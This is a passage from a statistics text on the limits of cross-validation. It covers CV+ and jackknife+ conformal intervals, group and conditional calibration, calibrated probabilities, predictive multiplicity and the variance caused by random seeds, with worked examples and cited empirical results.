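4. Use the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest of the $n$ sums as the upper end.

The method is called *CV+* in general and *jackknife+* when every fold is a single case. For the six points and a new input of $x=10$, CV+ gives these numbers:

| $x_i$ | Fold | Prediction at $x=10$ | Held-out error | Difference | Sum |
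|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10.4 | 0.3 | 10.1 | 10.7 |
| 4 | A | 10.4 | 1.0 | 9.4 | 11.4 |
| 2 | B | 10.5 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 12.0 |
| 5 | B | 10.5 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| 3 | C | 9.6 | 1.0 | 8.6 | 10.6 |
| 6 | C | 9.6 | 0.6 | 9.0 | 10.2 |

With $\alpha=20\%$, the interval runs from the smallest difference, 8.6, to the largest sum, 12.0. The simple interval runs from 8.8 to 11.8. Jackknife+ needs six lines instead of three and gives an interval from 8.6 to 12.3.

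The width of a CV+ interval can vary with the input, but only because the fold models disagree more at some inputs than at others. The interval is 3.05 wide at $x=3.5$ and 3.4 wide at $x=10$. If outcomes are noisier in one region but the fold models agree there, the interval will be no wider.

Jackknife+ guarantees coverage of at least $1-2\alpha$ for any distribution and any fitting procedure unaffected by the order of its training cases. To see why, we can use an example with 99 training cases, one new case and $\alpha=10\%$. For each pair among the 100 cases, we fit a model to the other 98 and compare its errors on the pair. We call a case *strange* if it has the larger error in at least 90 of its 99 comparisons.

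A strange case loses at most nine times. If there are $s$ strange cases, they have $s(s-1)/2$ comparisons among themselves, and each comparison produces at least one loss, or two if it is a tie. Therefore $s(s-1)/2\le 9s$, so at most 19 cases are strange. The new case is equally likely to be any of the 100, so it is strange with probability at most 19%. The interval can miss the outcome only if the new case's error is larger than the errors of at least 90 training cases, which makes the new case strange. The coverage is therefore at least 81%.

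For CV+ with $k$ folds the guaranteed coverage is slightly below $1-2\alpha$. The shortfall is the smaller of

$$\frac{2(k-1)}{n+k}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{n-k}{n(k+1)}.$$

With 1,000 cases, ten folds and a target of 90%, the guaranteed coverage is 78.2%. Barber and colleagues show that coverage falls close to $1-2\alpha$ in contrived examples, so no better general guarantee is possible. A more cautious variant guarantees $1-\alpha$. It extends the lowest and highest fold predictions by the full margin, and its intervals are usually too wide.

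In practice, coverage is usually close to the target. Barber and colleagues simulated least squares with 100 training cases and between 5 and 200 inputs, aiming for 90% coverage. The simple interval did well except when there were about as many inputs as cases, which makes the fit very unstable. Its coverage then fell to around 50%, while jackknife+ stayed near 90% with intervals only slightly wider. On three real datasets, with 200 training cases each, the two methods gave nearly identical results for ridge regression, random forests and neural networks.

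Stability explains the agreement. If removing one case rarely changes the prediction at a new input, the simple interval also has nearly the right coverage. In nearest-neighbour regression, for example, removing a case changes the prediction only if that case is one of the $K$ nearest neighbours of the new input, which has probability $K/n$. The simple interval then has coverage of at least $1-\alpha-2\sqrt{K/n}$. With one neighbour and 10,000 cases, a 90% interval has at least 88% coverage.

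All these guarantees are marginal, meaning that the stated probability is an average over inputs. This is because the proofs rely on exchanging the new case, including its input, with the training cases.

### A second model for the errors

To find out where a model does badly, an analyst can run cross-validation, record the loss on each held-out case, and fit a regression, called the *error model*, that predicts the loss from the input.

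With squared error, the error model estimates the procedure's average loss at each input. For the two types of patient in the earlier example, the values it estimates would be 1.5 and 9.5, while the risks of the model in use were 2 and 10. These values are close enough to show which patients are hard to predict.

An error model needs a lot of data. If the errors at some input are Gaussian with mean zero, the standard deviation of a squared error is $\sqrt2$ times its average, so estimating that average to within about 10% takes roughly 200 comparable cases. Where there are fewer, the error model also has to use less similar inputs, and its estimates depend on the assumption that the risk changes gradually between inputs. It would probably detect the patchy classifier's failures among patients over 80, but not failures that follow no pattern in the inputs.

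Chemists use this approach with models that predict a property such as toxicity from a molecule's structure. A model's *applicability domain* is the set of molecules for which its predictions are reliable enough to use. Simple definitions limit the new molecule's leverage or its distance from the nearest training molecule. Others use an error model and accept a molecule only if its estimated error is small enough.

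An error model has its own applicability domain. It learns from molecules in the dataset, so its estimate for a molecule from a new family is an extrapolation. The analyst can cross-validate the error model, but the result is again an average over molecules in the dataset.

Sometimes a pattern in the errors shows how to improve the predictions. Banerjee and Sarkar (2026), in *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive*, fitted a small neural network to 1,000 points on a curve that oscillates rapidly at one end and slowly at the other. Nearly all the bias was in the first fifth of the range, where the network had smoothed the oscillations away. They then fitted a separate network for each new input, using only the training cases nearest to it. With five neighbours, the median squared error across 50 simulated datasets fell from 0.023 to 0.003, but the fit was rough where the curve was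 smooth. With 20 neighbours, the fit was accurate there but missed the oscillations. Their method therefore chooses the number of neighbours separately for each input. This lowers the pointwise risk but does not estimate the remaining risk.

### Scaled errors and quantile regression

Conformal prediction can turn an error model into intervals that vary in width and still have guaranteed marginal coverage. The analyst fits a model $\hat\sigma(x)$ for the typical size of the error and divides each calibration error by it:

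$$s_i=\frac{|y_i-\hat f(x_i)|}{\hat\sigma(x_i)}.$$

The interval is $\hat f(x)\pm\hat q\,\hat\sigma(x)$, where $\hat q$ is the usual quantile of these scaled errors. The ranking argument still holds, provided that the calibration cases were not used to fit either model. A poor error model can't reduce the marginal coverage, but it makes the intervals too wide for some inputs and too narrow for others.

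*Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) estimates the ends of the interval directly. For a 90% interval, the analyst fits one model to predict the 5th percentile of the outcome at each input and another to predict the 95th. The range between the two predictions adapts to the input but may have the wrong coverage, since both models can overfit. The analyst therefore measures the distance from each calibration outcome to the nearer end of its range, counting it as negative if the outcome is inside. The analyst then moves both ends of every range outwards by the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(m+1)\rceil$-th smallest of these $m$ distances, or inwards if that distance is negative.

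Romano and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data in which the spread of outcomes varied strongly with the input:

| Method | Coverage | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal, constant width | 91.4% | 2.91 |
| Split conformal, locally adaptive | 91.7% | 2.86 |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 91.1% | 1.99 |

Shorter intervals with the same marginal coverage suggest that the third method makes its intervals wider mainly for inputs that are harder to predict. Sesia and Candès (2019) prove in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods* that, under additional assumptions, such intervals become efficient in large samples. In smaller samples, coverage is still guaranteed only on average across inputs, and average length can be misleading.

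The two types of patient show why. Suppose the model correctly predicts 20 days for everyone and recovery times are Gaussian with standard deviations of 1 and 3 days. The table gives the large-sample result for four ways of making a 90% interval, two of them with imperfect models of the spread:

| Method | Margin, type A | Margin, type B | Coverage, type A | Coverage, type B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
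| Constant width | 3.85 | 3.85 | 99.99% | 80.0% |
| Scaled errors, with spreads estimated as 1 and 2 | 2.09 | 4.18 | 96.3% | 83.7% |
| Quantile regression, with initial margins of 1.2 and 4.0 | 1.79 | 4.59 | 92.6% | 87.4% |
| Separate calibration for each type | 1.64 | 4.93 | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Every row has 90% coverage on average. The intervals in the second and third rows average 6.3 and 6.4 days, shorter than the 6.6 days in the last row, because they cover type B too rarely. An analyst who chose the method with the shortest intervals would pick the second row, although its coverage for type B is more than six percentage points too low.

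A conformal method ranks a quantity called the *score*, such as the absolute or scaled error. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* calls the choice of score "the single most important decision" in applying the method. A good score can make coverage nearly correct at each input, but the analyst cannot learn from the conformal step whether it has.

### Separate calibration for groups

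If the analyst knows which groups matter, they can use the method in the last row of the table, which fits one model to everyone and then computes a separate quantile from each group's calibration errors. By the ranking argument, each group then has at least 90% coverage, provided that the groups don't overlap and the analyst defined them without looking at the calibration outcomes.

*With Malice Towards None* (2019) applied this to a survey of 15,656 Americans, predicting how much medical care each would use. The usual conformal intervals had unequal coverage for white and non-white people. Calibrating separately for each group guarantees the target coverage for both. In this dataset, a prediction model fitted to everyone gave shorter intervals than separate models for the two groups.

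Equal coverage for two large groups can hide differences within them. *Posterior Conformal Prediction* (2024) looked at white people in the same survey whose other characteristics were more typical of non-white people. Calibration that combined race with a partition of the data gave white people as a whole the intended coverage, but gave this subgroup less. The paper's own method, which gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new one, raised the subgroup's coverage to about 90%, but with considerably longer intervals.

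Dividing the data more finely soon leaves too few cases per group. A 90% interval needs at least nine calibration cases, because with eight the formula asks for the ninth smallest of eight errors and the interval has to be infinite. A 95% interval needs at least 19. *Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups* (2024) shows the cost in a classification problem, where the method returns a set of possible labels. These are its results for one group with a sample size of 200:

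| Calibration | Coverage | Average number of labels in the set |
|---|---|---|
| All cases together | 89.4% | 1.76 |
| Every group separately | 99.9% | 3.98 |
| Groups selected from the data | 92.1% | 1.87 |

Calibrating separately for each group protects every group, but it does so by producing prediction sets that are too large to be of much use. The paper's method calibrates separately only for groups that appear to need it. With a sample size of 2,000, its sets for this group had 93.0% coverage and averaged 1.39 labels, compared with 90.5% coverage and 1.29 labels when all cases were calibrated together.

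Sometimes we don't know which group a new case belongs to. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) handles this on the medical survey with one prediction set that must reach the target coverage for either group. In the worse-covered group, the method came close to the target without the extreme width of sets built from white people's data alone, which also came close.

### Overlapping groups and reweighted populations

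People belong to many groups at once, and a patient may be over 60, diabetic and a smoker. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, cover overlapping groups by treating coverage as a set of weighted averages. Let $C(X)$ be the interval at input $X$. Coverage is exactly right at every input if and only if

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[w(X)\big(\mathbf 1\{Y\in C(X)\}-(1-\alpha)\big)\Big]=0$$

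for every weight function $w$, where $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. No method can achieve this without assumptions, as the previous section showed, but the analyst can ask for a limited collection of weights. A constant weight gives marginal coverage. A weight of 1 inside a group and 0 outside gives coverage for that group. A weight that rises with age gives coverage in a population with more old people.

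The method replaces the single threshold $\hat q$ with a threshold $g(x)$, a weighted sum of the chosen functions. It fits $g$ to the calibration scores by quantile regression, which minimises a total loss. A score $s$ adds $(1-\alpha)(s-g)$ to the loss if it lies above the threshold and $\alpha(g-s)$ if it lies below. At the minimum, adding a small multiple of any chosen function $w$ to $g$ leaves the total loss unchanged to first order, so the share of scores above the threshold, weighted by $w$, equals $\alpha$, apart from scores exactly on the threshold.

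The guarantee holds only if the fit includes the new case. Since the outcome of that case is unknown, the method refits the threshold for each possible outcome and keeps the outcomes whose scores do not exceed their thresholds. Gibbs and colleagues found a shortcut that avoids most of the refitting. In their simulations, ordinary quantile regression without the new case had noticeably low coverage when there was one function for every ten or twenty calibration cases.

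For a finite collection of groups, the method guarantees at least $1-\alpha$ coverage in each one. If the scores are continuous, the coverage of group $G$ exceeds this by at most

$$\frac{\text{number of groups}}{(n+1)\,P(X\in G)}.$$

If there are ten groups, coverage for a group that makes up a tenth of the population could exceed the stated level by as much as ten percentage points with 1,000 calibration cases, but by at most one point with 10,000. A randomised version of the method has exactly the stated coverage.

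Gibbs and colleagues tested their method on crime rates in American communities, with 650 cases for training, 650 for calibration and a coverage target of 90%. They reweighted the communities by the percentage of residents in each of four racial groups. Their method reached the target under all four weightings, but split conformal prediction reached it only for the unweighted average. Coverage also improved in communities with an especially high share of one group, although the method has no explicit guarantee for them.

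Another test used microscope images to identify which of 1,339 genetic treatments a cell had received. Split conformal prediction's coverage varied widely between laboratory experiments and cell types. A new image may have no record of its experiment, so the analyst can't calibrate by experiment directly. Gibbs and colleagues instead trained a model to estimate which experiment an image came from and used its probabilities as the weight functions. Coverage was then good in every group.

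Each added function extends the guarantee to more populations but makes the intervals longer, even if the function is unrelated to the outcome. With more functions than cases, the fit passes through every score and the interval becomes infinite. The analyst therefore has to decide in advance which populations matter most.

### Giving more weight to nearby cases

When no obvious groups exist, the analyst can calibrate with cases that resemble the new one. *Localised conformal prediction*, introduced by Leying Guan, weights each calibration score by how similar its input is to $x$ and takes a weighted quantile. It guarantees marginal coverage in samples of any size, but coverage at each input approaches the intended level only as the sample grows, and only with a suitable measure of similarity.

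Gibbs and colleagues compared this with a flexible version of their own method on the crime data. They measured coverage in two neighbourhoods, each with as much information as about 275 equally weighted communities. Both methods missed the target, but the newer one also estimates its coverage around any chosen input, and these estimates were accurate. The estimates showed, for example, that coverage was too low in communities with many older residents and too high in those with high incomes.

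Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, set a limit on how unevenly the misses may be spread. Let $a(z)$ be the miss rate in a neighbourhood of the point $z$, with nearer inputs counting more. Marginal coverage limits the average of $a(z)$. Their method instead guarantees, apart from a small correction for estimating the weights, that

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[a(Z)^2\big]}\;\le\;\alpha,$$

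where $Z$ is a random location. Squaring gives large miss rates more influence. With $\alpha=10\%$, at most a quarter of the locations can have a miss rate of 20% or more.

Each input normally has only one outcome, and a single hit or miss cannot be used to estimate the square of a miss rate. Lee and Ren therefore draw random locations and assign two calibration cases to each. If the local miss rate is $a$, two independent cases from that neighbourhood both miss with probability $a^2$. The method weights each pair by how close both cases are to the location and raises the threshold until the weighted share of double misses is at most $\alpha^2$.

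One of their simulations has an input spread evenly between 0 and 10. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 up to $x=8$ and 5 above it, and the target coverage is 80%. If the predictions were exactly right, a constant margin of 1.8 would give 80% coverage overall, with 93% below 8 and only 28% above. Limiting the squared miss rate, with very small neighbourhoods, would raise the margin to 3.8 and the coverage above 8 to 55%, while almost every interval below 8 would contain its outcome. The guarantee therefore improves coverage in the noisy region but still leaves it far below 80%.

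The method changes only the threshold, so the score still determines the shape of the intervals. When Lee and Ren used a score based on quantile regression, ordinary split conformal prediction already had low miss rates throughout, and the two methods gave similar intervals. When the task was to predict the number of growth rings in 4,177 abalones, the method's estimated local miss rates stayed below the target in almost all neighbourhoods, while those of split conformal prediction often did not.

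Powers higher than the square would penalise large miss rates more heavily, but they need far more data. With power $k$, the method assigns $k$ cases to each location and needs at least about $1/\alpha^k$ locations before it can return a finite interval. For $\alpha=10\%$, the minimum is about 200 calibration cases for the square and 500,000 for the fifth power.

### Calibrated probabilities

Many classifiers report a probability with each answer, and users often read it as the reliability of that answer. The probabilities are *calibrated* if they match observed frequencies. Among all cases with a predicted probability of 30%, for example, 30% turn out to be positive. Formally, if $\hat p(x)$ is the predicted probability,

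$$P\big(Y=1\mid\hat p(X)=p\big)=p\quad\text{for every } p.$$

Calibration only constrains the average over all cases that share a score. Suppose half the patients with a score of 30% have a true risk of 10% and the other half have a true risk of 50%. The score is perfectly calibrated, yet it is wrong for every one of them. A model that gives everyone the overall frequency is also calibrated, and so are the uniform and the patchy classifier if each assigns 90% confidence to all its answers.

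A loss on the probabilities can reveal some of what calibration leaves out. Let $c(p)$ be the true frequency of positive outcomes among cases with score $p$. The expected squared error of the probability is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p-Y)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p-c(\hat p))^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[c(\hat p)(1-c(\hat p))\big].$$

The first term is zero for a calibrated model. The second is smaller if the scores separate low-risk from high-risk cases. In the example, predicting 30% for everyone gives an error of $0.3\times0.7=0.21$, while predicting 10% for one half and 50% for the other gives an error of $(0.09+0.25)/2=0.17$. Cross-validation can therefore show that the second model is better, but not that 10% is the right risk for each patient in the first half, because that group may itself include patients with different risks.

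Poor calibration is fairly easy to correct with held-out data. *Temperature scaling* multiplies a neural network's raw scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities. The number used is the one that makes the held-out outcomes most likely. More flexible methods fit a curve from scores to observed frequencies. All these methods use only the score, so two patients with the same score still get the same probability.

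To check calibration, analysts usually sort held-out cases into bins by predicted probability and compare each bin's average prediction with the observed frequency of the outcome. Even a perfectly calibrated model will show gaps by chance, averaging about four percentage points in a bin of 100 cases with a true probability of 50%. Wider bins reduce this noise because they hold more cases, but errors in opposite directions can then cancel within a bin.

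### Predicting which questions a language model will get right

An error model for a language model can take a question as input and estimate the probability that the language model will answer it correctly. The developer collects questions with known answers, records which ones the language model gets right, and trains a classifier on the results. Accuracy is a poor measure of this classifier. If the language model is right 90% of the time, a classifier that always predicts a correct answer is also right 90% of the time, but it identifies no failures. The AUC is more informative because it measures how well the classifier ranks questions the language model gets right above those it gets wrong.

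The predictor can use the wording of the question, ratings of the knowledge and abilities the question demands, or the numbers the language model computes while processing it. In each case, what the predictor learns on one kind of question may not carry over to another. For example, a signal that predicts whether a model can recall a fact may be little help in predicting whether it will complete a long calculation.

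A new kind of task poses the same problem as a new chemical family, because the predictor has no record of success or failure on similar cases. Even within a familiar task, inputs that seem similar can differ in how often models get them right. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, most of the models failed one version of a spatial puzzle but solved three others that people had judged equivalent. A predictor that gave all four versions the same rating could have been right about their average success rate and badly wrong about the version that most models failed.

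## Why the k fitted models are not a sample of possible models

Ten-fold cross-validation fits ten models to produce one score. When all ten predict nearly the same risk for a patient, they agree largely because they learned from mostly the same cases. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that the procedure would have predicted the same risk for that patient if it had learned from a different sample. Other models with equally good scores can disagree about the patient far more than these ten do.

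### Three distributions over models

"Possible models" can mean the models that the procedure would produce from other samples from the same source. This is the distribution of fitted models from the first section, in which both the training set $D$ and the seed $S$ are new. The phrase can also mean the models that the procedure would produce from the actual dataset with new seeds.

A third meaning of "possible models" is every model that remains plausible given the actual data. A Bayesian posterior distribution weights each model by how well it explains the data and how likely it seemed beforehand. A *Rashomon set* contains, without weights, every model whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best model's. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events.

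The recovery-time example shows the difference. There the procedure predicted 21 days, the average of its ten patients, while the true average was 20.

| Meaning of "possible models" | Training data | Seed | Predictions in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from fresh training sets | new | new | centred on 20, variance 0.5 |
| Models from new seeds | fixed | new | always 21 |
| Plausible models (posterior) | fixed | not involved | centred on 21, variance about 0.5 |
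| Plausible models (training loss within 0.25 of the lowest) | fixed | not involved | every value from 20.5 to 21.5 |

The posterior in the third row assumes roughly Gaussian noise with a known variance and no prior preference for any value. It has the same width as the distribution in the first row but a different centre. For a neural network, the widths can also differ greatly.

For models from fresh training sets, the variance of the prediction at an input $x$ has two parts:

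$$\operatorname{Var}\big(\hat f(x)\big)=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_S[\hat f(x)]\big)}_{\text{data variance}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\operatorname{Var}_S(\hat f(x))\big]}_{\text{seed variance}}.$$

Retraining on the same data can reveal only the seed variance. It may also miss plausible models, because the training procedure may never return some models that fit equally well. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) makes a similar distinction for models that predict reoffending. A prediction can be arbitrary because several near-optimal models exist, or because the training data or the learning procedure could have been different.

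### What the folds provide

The fold models most resemble models from fresh training sets, but there are only $k$ of them and each is trained on only $n(k-1)/k$ cases. Their training sets also overlap heavily. Any two share $k-2$ of their $k-1$ folds, so with ten folds they have 8/9 of their cases in common, whereas two fresh samples from a large population would share almost none.

The sample mean shows how much the overlap matters. Let $\bar y$ be the mean of all $n$ outcomes, $\bar y_j$ the mean of fold $j$, and $\bar y^{(-j)}$ the mean without that fold. Then

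$$\bar y^{(-j)}-\bar y=-\frac{\bar y_j-\bar y}{k-1}.$$

With ten folds, leaving one out therefore moves the mean by only a ninth of that fold's deviation. If a single outcome has variance $\sigma^2$, the fold means have variance $k\sigma^2/n$, so the expected sample variance of the $k$ fitted means is

$$\frac{k\,\sigma^2}{n\,(k-1)^2}.$$

The true sampling variance of the mean is $\sigma^2/n$, which is $(k-1)^2/k$ times the variance among the k fitted means. With 100 outcomes, ten folds and $\sigma^2=1$, the standard deviation is 0.10 for means from fresh samples and about 0.035 for the ten fitted means.

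| Folds | Cases shared by two training sets | True variance divided by variance across the fits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0.5 |
| 5 | 75% | 3.2 |
| 10 | 89% | 8.1 |
| 100 (leave-one-out with 100 cases) | 99% | 98.0 |

The fits vary too much with two folds, because each is trained on only half the data, and too little with more folds. The *grouped jackknife* corrects for this by multiplying the variance across the fits by $(k-1)^2/k$. For the sample mean, this makes the variance estimate unbiased.

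An analyst who has kept the fold models can apply the same correction to their predictions at any input. Most analysts keep only the held-out losses, which cannot be used in place of the predictions. If each fold has 100 cases and the error rate is 10%, the fold scores have a standard deviation of three percentage points even if all ten models are identical, so a wide spread of scores is not evidence that the procedure is unstable. Models with similar fold scores can still disagree about individual cases.

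### When the correction fails

Even where the grouped jackknife is unbiased, ten fits give only a rough estimate of the variance, and fewer folds give a rougher one. For the mean of Gaussian outcomes, the corrected variance from ten fits falls between 0.3 and 2.1 times the true variance in 95% of samples. In the six-point example, the three lines predict 10.4, 10.5 and 9.6 at $x=10$. The standard deviation of these predictions is 0.49, which the correction raises to 0.57. The textbook formula for least squares, which assumes that the linear model is true, gives a standard error of 1.32.

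The correction also assumes that removing a fold changes the prediction roughly in proportion to how unusual that fold is, which is not true of procedures that make abrupt choices. Suppose we train the majority classifier on 100 fair coin flips, 60 of them ones and 40 zeros. Removing any ten labels leaves at least 50 ones and at most 40 zeros, so all ten fold models predict 1. Their variance is zero, and remains zero after multiplying by 8.1, although about half of fresh samples would have led to the opposite prediction.

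More folds can make this problem worse. If the procedure predicts the median of an even number of cases, leaving out one case always makes the prediction one of the two middle values. The estimated variance depends entirely on the gap between those two values, and it remains erratic however large the sample is. Leaving out a tenth of the cases shifts the median further and gives a better estimate.

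Random seeds cause an error in the other direction. If every fold model gets its own seed, overlapping training data do not reduce the seed variance. The variance across ten fits is then roughly the data variance divided by 8.1, plus the whole seed variance. Multiplying by 8.1 restores the data variance but makes the seed variance 8.1 times too large. If the data variance and seed variance are equal, the corrected total is about 4.6 times too large.

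Using the same seed in every fold does not reliably fix this for neural networks. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) confirms an earlier finding that changing a single bit of a network's starting weights can alter its predictions as much as varying all the usual random choices together, although the effect depends on how long the network is trained. A change in the training data could have a similar effect.

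Even an accurate variance may not be enough to tell whether a loan applicant would often have received the opposite decision. That depends on how much of the distribution lies on the other side of the threshold, which is hard to estimate from ten models fitted to overlapping data.

### How far equally good models can disagree

The error rates of two yes-or-no classifiers limit how often they can disagree. When they give different answers, exactly one of them is wrong, so the share of cases on which they disagree is at most the sum of their error rates. Two models that each have 10% error can disagree on up to 20% of cases.

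Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, measured how much disagreement real data allow. They start with the best classifier $h_0$ of a given type and consider the set $\mathcal S_\epsilon$ of all classifiers of that type whose training error is at most $\epsilon$ higher. Their two measures are

$$\text{ambiguity}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{h\in\mathcal S_\epsilon}\mathbf 1\{h(x_i)\ne h_0(x_i)\},\qquad
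\text{discrepancy}=\max_{h\in\mathcal S_\epsilon}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbf 1\{h(x_i)\ne h_0(x_i)\}.$$

Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one competing model gives a different answer from $h_0$. Discrepancy is the largest share of answers that would change if the analyst replaced $h_0$ with one competing model.

Their smallest example has 100 cases, 25 at each corner of a square. The outcome is "yes" at two opposite corners and "no" at the other two. A straight line cannot separate the two outcomes, and the four best linear classifiers each get one corner wrong. Any two of these classifiers disagree on 50 cases, the most that their error rates of 25% allow. Discrepancy is therefore 50%, and ambiguity is 100% because there is no case on which all four classifiers agree.

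The experiments on real data used eight datasets on reoffending and related outcomes in the United States, with an exact search over all linear classifiers. On 5,380 cases from a study of the COMPAS risk score, the best classifier had a test error of 33.4%. Among classifiers within one percentage point of the best training error, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. Across the eight datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. When the outcome was rearrest for a violent crime, ambiguity affected 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of white people.

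These are worst-case figures, and an ordinary retraining would change far fewer decisions. For ambiguity, the search may pick a different competing model for each person, including models that no standard procedure would return. When Marx and colleagues fitted 1,100 logistic regressions with different penalties to the COMPAS data, they found an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%. The worst-case figures are higher because they cover all the competing models that the data don't rule out, not just those found by varying the penalty.

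*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) examines how equally good models behave under new conditions. It calls a procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the original source.

One of their examples is a standard model of epidemics. If people transmit a disease at rate $\beta$ and stay infectious for $d$ days on average, early cases grow at the rate $\beta-1/d$. A disease with $\beta=0.4$ and $d=5$ therefore starts out growing at 0.2 per day, as does one with $\beta=0.3$ and $d=10$. But the number of people infected at the same time would peak at 15% of the population in the first case and 30% in the second. Holding out some of the early days cannot show which forecast is right, because both models predict those days equally well.

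Image classifiers showed the same pattern. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common network for recognising objects, with different seeds. They also further trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already been trained on another image collection. They tested both sets on ImageNet, the source of the training images, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

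| | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 75.9% | 86.2% |
| Two models disagree on ImageNet | 16.0% | 6.4% |
| Accuracy on ObjectNet | 25.9% | 52.0% |
| Two models disagree on ObjectNet | 50.9% | 25.3% |

The ImageNet accuracies of the ResNet-50 copies had a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points, yet two copies gave different labels to about one image in six. On heavily pixelated images, the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, and a copy's ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of how well it did.

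The problem also occurs in linear models. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants, each using a different selection from groups of closely correlated variants. The models did about equally well on British test data, but their accuracy varied much more in people of other backgrounds. The correlation between the models' accuracy rankings in the two populations was only 0.135.

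### Are some seeds better than others?

A seed with a higher test score does not necessarily produce a better model. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) separated the sources of variation in five deep-learning tasks, with 200 runs for each source. Resampling the data caused the most variation in test scores. New starting weights usually caused less than half as much variance. Changing the order of the training cases and repeating the search for good settings each caused about as much as new starting weights.

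In the three classification tasks where Bouthillier and colleagues made the comparison, the effect of resampling was about as large as one would expect from the limited number of test cases alone, so even this effect was not mainly due to differences in model quality.

Jordan trained the same small image classifier 60,000 times to test the effect of the random seed. The networks were right on 94.42% of the 10,000 test images on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst. Jordan then split the test images in half. The quarter of networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so scoring above average on the test set was almost entirely luck.

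To estimate the real differences, Jordan first calculated how much the scores would vary if each network's errors on different images were independent. If a share $\varepsilon_i$ of the networks gets image $i$ wrong, the variance of the score would be

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i).$$

This gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.149. The small excess implies that the networks' true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 0.033 points. Their model risks are therefore almost equal, so choosing the seed with the best test score would barely improve true accuracy.

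Networks trained with different seeds have nearly equal risk but make different mistakes. Among the networks, 36.2% labelled one test image correctly and 60.7% labelled another correctly. Knowing whether a network was right about one of these images gave almost no information about whether it was right about the other.

When the outcome is yes or no and the networks are collectively calibrated, two networks disagree on average about as often as a single network is wrong. Suppose a share $q$ of the networks predicts "yes" for a certain kind of case. Collective calibration means that "yes" is the right answer for a share $q$ of those cases. Two randomly chosen networks then disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$. A single network is wrong with the same probability, since it either predicts "yes" when the answer is "no" or the reverse.

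The same assumptions imply that changing only the seed gives the test score a variance of about the error rate divided by $2n$. With a 10% error rate and 10,000 test cases, the standard deviation is 0.22 points, and two networks would disagree on about 1,000 cases. Jordan found that this variance formula was accurate for 511 yes-or-no tasks based on the same images. The rule that disagreement roughly equals the error rate is less accurate with many classes; among the copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, disagreement was only about two-thirds of the error rate.

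Jordan also found cases in which some seeds do produce better models than others. Across 1,000 runs of further training on a language task, the true accuracy of BERT-large, a language model from 2018, had a standard deviation of 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for its smaller version. Differences between seeds also grew when the test images differed from the training images. The standard deviation was 0.257 points on a collection of sketches, compared with 0.034 on ordinary images. D'Amour and colleagues had likewise found larger differences on altered images.

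### Medical images and the source of the randomness

In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) measured how many individual cases get predictions that depend on the seed. They trained 1,500 networks on five kinds of medical image, including X-rays and blood cells. For each combination of dataset and network type, they trained 50 copies that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer.

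In the main experiments, statistical tests could distinguish only two of the networks from the most accurate one in their group. But the 50 copies of a network disagreed on between 1.2% of test cases, for one type of network on blood cells, and 50%, for another on breast ultrasound. A case counts as a disagreement even if only one copy differs, so these percentages would tend to rise with more copies. Also, when there are few test cases, failing to find a statistical difference is weak evidence that networks are equally good. In one breast ultrasound group, accuracies differed by up to 16 points, and the test still could not rule out chance.

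Lockfisch and colleagues also compared a smaller and a larger version of the same network. On two datasets, the larger version was 4.4 points more accurate, and the share of cases on which all copies agreed rose by 10 and 13 points. On the other three datasets, accuracy and agreement hardly changed. A more flexible model therefore doesn't have to be less consistent if the flexibility makes it more accurate.

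Models can also agree and be wrong. All 50 copies gave some images the same wrong diagnosis, so comparing seeds could not have exposed those errors.

It remains unclear which random choices matter most. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) varied them one at a time and found that the starting weights caused most of the disagreement between networks of similar accuracy. Ambiguity reached about 50%. Networks that differed only in the order of the training cases, or in which parts were randomly switched off during training, were more accurate on average and disagreed less. Bouthillier and colleagues had found that starting weights and training order were about equally important for test scores. Both results can be true, because a random choice can change many individual predictions while barely changing the average error.

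Averaging the predictions of $M$ networks with different seeds divides the seed variance by $M$. In one of Jordan's experiments, averaging also raised accuracy from 87.5% for single networks to 91.2% for a large group. But the networks all learn from the same dataset, so averaging them does not remove the data variance.

### The risk of one patient

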